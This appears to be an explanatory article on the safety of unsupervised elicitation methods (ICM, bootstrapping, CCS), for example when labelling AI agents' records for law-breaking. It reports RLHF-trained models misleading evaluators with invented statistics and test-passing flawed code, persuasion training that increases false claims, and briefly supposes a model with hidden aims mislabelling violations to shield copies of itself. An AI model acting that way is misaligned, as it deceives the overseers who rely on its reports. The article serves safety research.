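# The Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation: What Can Go Wrong When Language Models Are Trained Without Labels

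## What unsupervised elicitation is and why labels run out

Unsupervised elicitation is a group of methods for getting a language model to use what it learned from ordinary text on a task for which nobody can supply the correct answers. Developers describe the task, give the model examples without answers, and train or steer it using its own judgments about them. The usual methods depend on people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and for some tasks nobody can.

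A laboratory that runs thousands of AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long jobs such as moving money, drafting filings or writing software, might want a classifier that reads records of what the agents did and flags those in which an agent broke the law. Reviewers can spot and label crude violations, but even a competent reviewer could read a full record and miss a subtle one, such as a month of small transfers that are recognizable as laundering only when compared with two other accounts. Training a classifier in the ordinary way requires many such records with correct labels, which the reviewers can't reliably provide. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a use where an inadequate method could go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically.

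### Where labels normally come from

A language model starts as a *base model*, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Predicting text well requires knowledge of what it describes, so a base model ends up with some grasp of subjects such as arithmetic, contracts and embezzlement. But it has no particular tendency to tell the truth about them. If the prompt is the opening of a pamphlet full of false claims, the model will tend to continue with more false claims, because that is how the pamphlet would most likely continue.

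Developers then use labels to turn this predictor into something useful. A *label* is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "true", "illegal", or "response A is better". Some labels are demonstrations, which are good answers that people write for the model to imitate. Others are preference ratings, where people pick the better of two outputs. Paying people to judge every output during training would cost too much, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model with reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

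*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the weak point of this procedure with three quantities. R* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. R^human is 1 if a person with limited time judges the answer correct. R^train is the score used in training, an easier-to-compute approximation of R^human. Training directly optimizes only R^train. This also raises R* where people check answers reliably, but elsewhere R^train and R^human can both rise while R* stays the same.

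### What happens when people cannot judge

Demonstrations contain the mistakes of the people who write them. If the lawyers who write sample verdicts overlook some way of splitting payments to dodge a reporting rule, a classifier that imitates them perfectly will overlook it too, even if the base model had learned enough to catch it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task on which models do better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were 60% accurate on the test pairs. The model reached 80% using labels it had generated itself through internal coherence maximization (ICM), a search for the labels that the model can best predict from one another. This matched its accuracy with the benchmark's own reference labels, which researchers call *golden labels*, and beat its accuracy when prompted with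 the annotators' labels. The comparison favors ICM slightly more than it appears to, because the annotators' labels on the 48 training examples were only 53.8% accurate, which is close to chance.

Ratings bring a different trouble, since they reward whatever convinces the rater. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues set out to measure this with real people. In one task a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and 35 freelance evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes for each, with freedom to run tests. After RLHF the evaluators approved more answers (between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more, depending on the setting), but correctness barely moved. The telling figure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people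 accepted:

| Setting | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chat ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. The story model had become better at inventing statistics and at keeping a bad argument consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few simple tests a student would think to run.

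In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge those numbers. They examined the code and found that the story model had seen only the opening of each story, which they estimate was not enough to settle the question in roughly 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model had not seen the story at all. Under those conditions, a model has little to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer story model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. However, they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replied that they deliberately hid the story from the reward model because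 real judges lack the time to check long sources.

The critique seems right that the table above does not measure what ordinary RLHF does. It is less clear how the critique applies to the law-breaking classifier, where the judge is assumed not to know the answer but the model may well know it. In the original experiment, usually neither the model nor the judge could see the answer, and in the repaired one both could. Nobody in this exchange tested the case that matters here, in which the model knows the answer and the judge cannot tell whether it is right.

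Two later papers provide independent support for the 2024 study's findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on a benchmark with a marketplace setting. After RLHF, the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, but every kind of misleading language the study tracked also became more frequent, including weasel words and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements). In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model was rewarded only for shifting a listener's stated belief, regardless of correctness, and was supposed to choose its material from a fixed set of evidence. Training still increased its use of false information and misrepresentation, especially against listeners who were hard to persuade. This setup was extreme by design, so it provides little evidence about how much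 of everyday RLHF works this way.

Giving reviewers more time and an internet connection may not make them more accurate than the model they are checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested roughly this arrangement. They paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each participant saw an answer from GPT-4, was told that such answers were usually but not always right, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Final accuracy was 74% in one group and 73% in another that also had research tips from the model. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done about as well by accepting all of them. After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller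 for those. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. The model was old and the reviewers were not experts, but the laboratory still has to worry about reviewers who pass a record because they found nothing to contradict it.

Raters can be unreliable on easy material too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Averaging over more raters reduces this kind of noise but doesn't correct an error that all the raters share.

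### Eliciting as against teaching

If people cannot supply the answers, the remaining hope is that the base model already has them. *Teaching* a model means giving it information or a skill that it lacks, while *eliciting* means getting it to use what it already has. A base model trained on statutes, court reports and accounts of fraud may already represent the difference between lawful and unlawful conduct quite well. If so, training only has to make it report that difference when asked.

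The distinction limits what elicitation can do. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. No model could have known about this preference, and their unsupervised method did no better than guessing. The method also still needs human input such as a task description, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work. For example, someone has to write down that the question is whether the agent broke the law, but no one has to supply the answers.

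Two related approaches also try to get past the limits of human judgment and are easily confused with unsupervised elicitation. The three differ in which labels the developers supply.

| Approach | Labels on the hard task | Labels on other tasks | For the law-breaking classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised elicitation | None from outside; the model makes its own | None | Unmarked records of agents' actions |
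| Easy-to-hard generalization | None | Reliable labels on an easier task | Obvious crimes and obviously innocent records, correctly marked |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Labels from a weaker supervisor, some of them wrong | None | The subtle records, marked by reviewers or a small model that often err |

Easy-to-hard generalization assumes that what a model learns on easy cases is also what matters on hard ones. The easy and hard cases can differ greatly. Canavan and colleagues trained one such method on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to school mathematics and malicious computer commands. Weak-to-strong generalization assumes that a capable model will learn what its supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, so their results provide no direct evidence about those methods.

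### The tools

Most of the methods come down to a few operations on a model. The simplest uses *log-probabilities*. A language model assigns every possible next token a probability, and the log-probability is the logarithm of that number. The laboratory can put an agent's record into a prompt that ends with "Did the agent break the law?" and compare two continuations:

score = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

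If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the model assigns both answers the same probability. A number that ranks claims from less to more likely to be true is called a *truth score*.

*Few-shot prompting* places several labeled examples in the prompt before the new case and leaves the model unchanged. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a set of examples and changes its weights, so the effects last.

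Other methods use the model's internal computations instead of its output. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of those numbers, that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a claim is true. Researchers often grade both probes and prompts by *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a laboratory with an excellent AUROC must still decide how high a score should trigger an investigation.

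The laboratory could manufacture labels by instructing some agents to break the law in secret, then train a probe on the results. A 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They used a type of probe that had earlier reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On their own RLHF-trained model, this type of probe did little better than chance at identifying incorrect programs. Planted misconduct may look different inside a model from misconduct that arises by itself. Alternatively, the RLHF-trained model may not have represented its incorrect programs as wrong, in which case the probe had nothing to detect.

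### The safety question

In deployment, developers have a base model, a written description of a concept, and a set of hard, unlabeled examples. The method scores each example, and people act on the scores. The safety question is what could justify their belief that the scores follow the described concept and are extreme only where the model has the knowledge to support them. Benchmarks answer an easier version of this question, because researchers have labels that they hide from the method and then use to grade it. Canavan and colleagues did this, but pointed out that no such labels would exist for a task beyond human ability.

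The scores can be wrong because they track a concept other than the intended one. For example, records of illegal conduct may tend to mention large sums or sound evasive, and a classifier that sorts agents by tone could appear accurate on every case a reviewer can check. The scores can also be too extreme when the model has no basis for an answer. The law may be unsettled, or the record may omit the decisive fact. The score should then be near the middle, but a method that forces every example towards "true" or "false" will put it at one end.

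Self-training can also reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose the base model is slightly inclined to classify split payments as lawful. It labels them lawful, the developers fine-tune it on those labels, and in the next round it produces the same labels with more confidence. To an outside observer, the growing agreement looks like progress.

All of this assumes that the model has no aim of its own. A model with an aim that its developers did not intend and do not know about might label certain violations as lawful because that serves the aim. The agents under review could even be copies of the model that labels their records. Canavan and colleagues leave such deliberate interference outside their study, and their experiments deal with methods that fail even when the model does not interfere.

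## How a model labels its own training data

The laboratory could ask the base model about each agent's record separately and train on the answers, but base models do badly at this. With no examples in the prompt, the Llama models that Wen and colleagues used were right between 48% and 60% of the time on the three benchmarks described below, which is close to chance. ICM instead scores the labels as a set, on the assumption that if they all follow one concept the model has learned, such as lawfulness, the model can predict each label from the rest.

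### Scoring a set of labels

Every labeled set D gets a score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. To compute it, a program takes each example in turn, puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and reads off the log-probability that the base model assigns to the label in question. P(D) is the sum of these numbers:

P(D) = Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labeled examples)

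If the model could predict every label with certainty, P(D) would be zero. Otherwise it is negative, and it falls as the labels get harder to predict.

I(D) counts contradictions under rules that the researchers write beforehand. For example, two solutions to the same math problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" can't be true together with "B is better than A". For the agents' records, the laboratory could list each record twice, once with the claim that the agent broke the law and once with the claim that it did not, and forbid giving both the same label. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

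The score needs I(D) because language models tend to continue patterns. After reading thirty examples all labeled "true", a model will predict "true" for the next example almost regardless of its content, so a set in which every example has the same label is very predictable.

An appendix to the January 2026 version of the paper illustrates the score with four statements, which favor lying, honesty, hacking a program's tests, and writing correct code. The first two contradict each other, and so do the last two. The coherent labeling is false, true, false, true. Suppose (the probabilities here are invented) that the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9 given the other three. There are no contradictions, so the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9 = −21.1. If all four statements are labeled true instead, and the repetition raises each probability to 0.95, predictability contributes 50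 × 4 × ln 0.95 = −10.3. The penalty is 4, because the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs once in each order. The total is −14.3, so the nonsensical labeling scores higher than the coherent one.

The penalty is outweighed because α multiplies only the predictability term. At α = 50, one contradictory pair lowers U as much as a fall in a single label's probability from 0.95 to about 0.91. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a separate step to repair them.

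Mutual predictability also measures how well labels fit a shared pattern but not how likely that pattern was to begin with, and no repair step corrects this. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, places ICM in a family of self-training methods that look for outputs with a high *joint likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to the whole set at once. ICM's sum is a substitute for this quantity (statisticians call such a sum a pseudo-likelihood), and the two can differ. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to two records having the same verdict, and 0.5 to that verdict being guilty. The joint probability of two guilty verdicts is then 0.5, but in ICM's sum each verdict gets a probability of 1, because it is predicted from the other. The paper also proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model is already a good approximation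 to whatever process generated the data. The laboratory has to assume that its model meets this condition, because it can't confirm this from how well the labels fit together.

### Searching for the labels

With two possible labels and 2,560 examples there are 2^2560 labelings, far too many to try. ICM builds up a single labeling by trial and error:

1. Pick about eight examples, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
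2. Draw another example. It can be one that already has a label, so the search can revisit earlier mistakes. Unlabeled examples that a rule connects to labeled ones get extra weight in the draw, for instance 100 times the usual amount.
3. Put the current labeled set in the prompt and give the drawn example whichever label the base model finds more probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, go through the combinations that the rule allows for that pair and take the one with the highest U.
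5. Compare U with its value before the change. Keep the change if U rose. If U fell by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines as the search goes on. Return to step 2.

The search starts with eight labeled examples as a compromise. With none, the model has little idea what the task is. When Wen and colleagues instead labeled everything at the start, either at random or with the model's unaided guesses, the search often got stuck in a bad labeling. Even when they made all the initial labels wrong on one benchmark, accuracy dropped only moderately, because the search later corrected many of the early labels.

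Repair comes before the comparison in step 5 because a correct new label may contradict several wrong labels that agree with one another. Without the repair, the search would tend to reject the correct label. However, the published pseudocode applies a repair only if doing so raises U, so on a literal reading a high-scoring contradiction like the "all true" set could remain.

Step 5 is based on *simulated annealing*, a search technique named after the slow cooling of metal. Bad moves are allowed early on so that the search doesn't settle too soon. The temperature at step n is 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n). Because U is a sum, a newly labeled example with probability 0.9 adds 50 × ln 0.9, or about −5.3 points, unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. The chance of accepting a drop of that size is 59% at the first step, 5% at the hundredth and 1% at about the 2,500th. This may be why a large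 α can make the search reject new labels too often. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered α to 20 or 30, based on the speed of the search rather than accuracy on labeled data.

When the search ends, researchers use the labels in place of human labels, either as examples in the prompt or as data for fine-tuning the base model.

### Results on benchmarks and on an assistant

Wen and colleagues turned three datasets into true-or-false questions. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and the task is to say whether a proposed solution is correct, including its intermediate steps. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced the golden labels by checking the steps against the dataset's own solutions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the task is to mark each of several answers as true or false. Alpaca contains pairs of responses to a user's request, and the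 task is to say which is more helpful and harmless. The training sets had between 2,048 and 2,560 examples. The fourth row of the table is the blog-author task, on which ICM had done better than people.

| Task | Accuracy with golden or human labels | With labels from GPT-4o | With ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
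| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Gender of a blog's author | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

These results are striking for a method that starts from eight randomly labeled examples. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of them and reran the experiments from a copy of the data with the labels removed. The comparison on Alpaca is less demanding than it looks, because each human-labeled training example had only one annotator's opinion, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four.

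They also checked whether the base models simply tolerate noisy labels. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with the ICM labels always did better than prompts with the flipped ones. They guess that ICM's labels agree more closely with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's wrong labels also fit that understanding, which makes those errors easy for the model to learn.

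Without the contradiction rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label.

ICM in this form can't handle long inputs, because all the labeled examples have to fit into one prompt. That would rule out most agents' records, and it ruled out the long conversations that Anthropic, where many of the team worked, uses to train its assistants. Wen and colleagues wrote a "scalable" variant for long inputs. The base model first labels everything unaided. Within each group of connected examples, the program keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. It then splits the data into several parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the part left out. It repeats this for each part over several rounds. The variant never computes U and has no temperature. It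 also starts by labeling everything, and the original search often got stuck when it started that way.

The researchers used this variant to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model on them. They then used the reward model to train an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet over 250,000 reinforcement-learning episodes. This assistant did better on chat and safety than one trained from human labels, but worse on math and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models judged the comparison, so the results reflect that model's ratings and offer little evidence about tasks for which no one at the company could have supplied the preferences.

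The reward models were also tested on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. In the paper's first version, which used smaller Haiku models, the unsupervised reward model beat the human-supervised one by 75.0% to 72.2%. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the unsupervised model's average rose to 79%, but it fell behind the model trained on human labels. On the hard chat and math questions, most of the reward models were near chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues find the advantage of human labels unsurprising, since good outside labels can add to a model's abilities. They still expect unsupervised methods to win once models are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks. That may be right, but in this comparison human labels helped the stronger model more than the weaker one.

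### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM produced its results. They tested several parts without the search for mutually predictable labels, using the same datasets and similar settings.

The crudest method tested was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of a prompt full of golden labels. Four random examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model the format of the task and what kind of question it is answering. The first step of ICM gives the model the same information.

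Shrivastava and colleagues express such gains as a share of the possible improvement:

gap recovered = (method − unaided model) / (golden labels − unaided model)

If the unaided model scores 50% and golden labels bring it to 70%, a method that reaches 64% has recovered 14 of the 20 points, or 70% of the gap. Putting random labels in the prompt recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on labels produced this way recovered between 62% and 96%.

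On GSM8K, prompts with random labels leveled off at about 61% accuracy, while prompts with golden labels kept improving to about 68%. To close this gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used *bootstrapped few-shot prompting*, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. The model first labels a random batch without any examples. Eight of those answers, half "true" and half "false", go into the prompt for a second batch, and the answers to the second batch go into a longer prompt of up to 128 examples. One round was enough for a clear gain on TruthfulQA, while GSM8K needed two. Keeping only the most confident answers from each round added little over several rounds.

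The best of the simple methods combined bootstrapping with a consistency rule. For example, when solutions to a math problem disagreed, the program marked the model's highest-scored solution as true, along with any others that reached the same number, and marked the rest false. The combined method recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning. Anthropic likewise writes on its alignment blog that bootstrapped labels are often about as accurate as ICM's.

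These results are evidence against Wen and colleagues' explanation for ICM's success, which is that mutual predictability is the most important part of the score and the consistency rule mainly protects against degenerate solutions. A researcher who mentored the follow-up work wrote in the comments on their announcement that he had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the work, also thought that consistency mattered more, along with the words in the prompt that name the concept, such as "truthfulness".

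But bootstrapping doesn't entirely remove mutual predictability. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, each new label depends on earlier ones, so the labels often become more predictable from one another even though the procedure isn't designed to make them so. Their experiments show that a model can get most of the benefit without the compute-intensive search. The scalable variant of ICM also suggests this, since it relabels data with a model that has learned from earlier labels and then enforces consistency. It is therefore closer to bootstrapping than to the original algorithm.

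These comparisons may make ICM look slightly worse than it is, because its figures come from the original paper, where the prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat the space before a word as part of that word, so a prompt that already ends in a space tends to lead them towards a number. Removing the space improved accuracy a little with no examples and more with random ones.

The blog-author result also looks different after the follow-up. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the unaided base model and 80% for ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the unaided model and about 78% with golden labels. They aren't sure why the figures differ, though the prompts may be part of it. By their measurements, the unaided model was already well ahead of the human annotators, which left only about three points for an elicitation method to recover. The task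 is therefore a weak test of elicitation methods, though it is still a good example of a model outperforming people.

### More data, leaked answers and a failed rerun

All these comparisons used about 2,000 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have golden labels for more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their experiments with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on golden labels improved by roughly 10 percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods didn't improve, and some fell to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

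The gap probably grows because 30,000 correct answers teach a model something new. If so, the close match with golden labels in the earlier results reflects the small training sets as much as the quality of the labels. The collapses happened when the model kept producing new labels during training. Generating one fixed set of labels beforehand avoided the collapses, but the methods that used random or bootstrapped examples still gained nothing from the larger dataset. The study didn't test ICM at that size, so it is unknown whether ICM would also fall behind.

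Running it would have taken a lot of compute. Every step of the search recomputes mutual predictability, which takes one pass through the model for each example labeled so far. Labeling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 passes, or some 33,000 for 256 examples and more than 3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Wen and colleagues report that ICM needs only two to four iterations per example. The first version of their paper called these iterations "forward passes", which greatly understated the compute required. The January version corrects the wording.

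TruthfulQA has a separate problem because its consistency rule came from the golden labels. The rules for math solutions and paired responses rest on logic that anyone could apply without knowing the answers. The TruthfulQA rule required two answers to the same question to share a label if their golden labels matched and to have opposite labels if they didn't. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all false, so the rule forces all four to get the same label. A model that can identify only London as false then labels the other three correctly too. Since the four answers also contradict one another, marking them all true looks implausible to the model, which pushes the search further towards marking them all false.

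Wen and colleagues had removed the labels from the data file when they checked their results, but this would not stop the leak if the groupings stayed in. When they tested without the rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, which suggests that the leak explains only part of the 90.9%. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to make their numbers comparable, so the TruthfulQA figures for their own consistency-based methods have the same flaw.

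Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM using the code Wen and colleagues had published. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog-author task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that these runs used the same settings as the original experiments, but Shrivastava and colleagues report no explanation from them for the difference. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team that they had run into similar problems.

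A researcher with golden labels could have stopped the Alpaca run near its peak accuracy and kept a good training set. Without golden labels, the laboratory could not measure accuracy, so it would let the search finish and train a classifier on labels that were mostly wrong. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong result that nobody notices because there are no correct labels to compare it with. It is unclear whether the score U showed any sign of trouble as accuracy fell, because the published plots track only accuracy.

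Shrivastava and colleagues describe their test conditions as idealized. Each dataset had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples and an objective answer to every question, and no other property of the examples stood out to the model more than correctness did. Canavan and colleagues, largely the same team, later argued that datasets of this kind may have led researchers to overestimate the methods.

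### Coherence apart from accuracy

Later work supports the view that coherent labels have some value of their own. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict the opinions and preferences of particular groups, such as Nigerians, Republicans or users who want short factual answers. Feng also helped develop ICM. A Llama 3.1 70B base model labeled the examples, and the chat version of the same model then answered new questions with those examples in its prompt. ICM labels did about as well as golden ones, scoring 71.7% against 71.2% on an international opinion survey, 81.9% against 81.0% on an American one, and 78.7% against 79.2% on preferences between responses. On a fourth task, writing open-ended answers on behalf of a political group, the model scored 4.29 out of 5 with ICM labels and 4.44 with golden ones.

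Mahbub and colleagues then randomly changed the ICM labels, keeping accuracy the same but making the labels less predictable from one another. Performance dropped by about eight points on both surveys and by less on the other tasks. On the international survey, the changed labels were no better than no examples.

That seems hard to reconcile with the finding that purely random labels help so much. The difference between the models may explain it. A base model has to learn the task from the examples, so even badly labeled ones help, whereas a chat model can already answer survey questions and needs the examples only for information about the group. Mahbub and colleagues didn't compare ICM with bootstrapping, which would probably also have produced coherent labels. Their experiment is good evidence that coherence helps, but it doesn't show that ICM's search is necessary to achieve it.

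The benefit also depended on the model. Across six models, ICM's labels usually gave most of the improvement that golden labels would have given. But on three of the four tasks, the smallest model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, performed worse with ICM's labels than with no examples.

In a further experiment, Mahbub and colleagues supplied four correct labels for each of the three countries on which ICM had done worst, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. They chose questions where the model's own labels were least predictable, held the correct labels fixed, and ran the search again. Accuracy improved for all three countries, and for Nigeria it rose by more than thirty points to 70%. Four labels on randomly chosen Nigerian questions led to only 42%. For all three countries, the labels from the original search had a higher coherence score than those from the new search but were less accurate.

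## Why consistent answers need not be true

Despite Mahbub and colleagues' results for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, there is a serious argument for expecting coherent answers to be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made it for a method that looks for truth in a model's activations without using labels. In outline:

1. The model's activations represent whether a statement is true.
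2. Truth obeys logical rules. A claim and its negation can't both hold, and one of them must.
3. Few other features of the activations obey these rules.
4. Therefore a search for a feature that obeys the rules will find truth.

There is some reason to believe that models represent truth. True sentences tend to follow other true sentences, so a model that tracks a text's accuracy will predict the rest of it better. But Burns and colleagues point out that the model must be able to evaluate whether a statement is true and must do so as it processes the text, and they don't know exactly when both conditions hold. The rule about negation is a safe assumption for clear-cut questions, but not for questions where the law is unsettled. The weakest premise is that few other features obey the rules, and the argument fails without it.

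### How CCS works

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) trains a probe on unlabeled questions. It first turns each question into a *contrast pair*, the same text completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". For an agent's record, x⁺ would be the record followed by "Did the agent break the law? Yes", and x⁻ would be the same text ending in "No". CCS then runs the model on both texts and saves the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last token. The model's weights do not change.

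The two halves of a pair differ in two ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The difference in the last word is the same for every pair, so a probe could easily latch on to it. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of each group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  
φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean over all the texts ending in "Yes" and μ⁻ the mean over all those ending in "No". Suppose one activation averages 5 in the "Yes" group and 1 in the "No" group. A record with values of 5.5 and 0.5 becomes +0.5 and −0.5, while a record with 4.5 and 1.5 becomes −0.5 and +0.5. Before the subtraction the "Yes" text had the higher value in both records. Afterwards the order depends on the record. (A side effect is that a linear probe can't answer "yes" to every record in its training set, even if every agent did break the law.)

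The probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²  
confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

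The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0. Each would be useless alone, as these examples show:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe could satisfy the consistency term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, or the confidence term alone by answering 0 to everything. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the version with the lowest sum of the two terms. The final score for a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 for the top row.

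The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". If training reverses the sign of θ and b, every probability p becomes 1 − p. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 changes to 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss stays the same. In the laboratory's case, the reversed probe would clear every guilty agent and flag every innocent one. Burns and colleagues handled this in their experiments by scoring the probe both ways on the test set and keeping the better result. The reported accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%, and the method uses one bit of information from the labels.

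They also describe a way to tell, without labels, which end of the probe's scale means "true". If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, exactly one of them is true, so "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true. The end where the probe puts "both are true" is therefore the false end. This works only if the model can evaluate such combined statements, and they did not try the method.

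### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with questions about film and product reviews, news topics, short stories and everyday reasoning. They sampled up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of each answer. The results below are averages over five models and exclude a sixth, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Labels used | Average accuracy | Variation between prompts (standard deviation) |
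|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | None | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| The same, adjusted to give each answer half the time | None | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | One bit, for the direction | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Supervised probe | All | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the adjusted answers by four points, closing about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. Much of the gain came from one model, T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. The average gain over the other four models was under two points, and CCS did worse on one of them, RoBERTa. Still, CCS did better than chance without using any labels or model outputs, which it could easily have failed to do.

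A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so the direction CCS finds isn't tied to one kind of question. CCS also doesn't just reproduce the model's output. Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before the questions, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's adjusted answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

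The drop may only mean that the odd prompt confused the model, rather than that the model gave false answers while its activations held the true ones. Most of the other models ignored the absurd answers, and a list of correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd one. The accuracy of CCS also depended on which activations it used. With those from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that produces the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

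These results are decent evidence that models represent something close to truth on questions that people can answer. They are weaker evidence that logical consistency helps, because a simpler method that ignores it did almost as well. This method, the *PCA probe* (short for principal component analysis), finds the direction in which the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) vary most across pairs. It then answers "yes" or "no" according to which side of zero a pair's difference falls on along that direction. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

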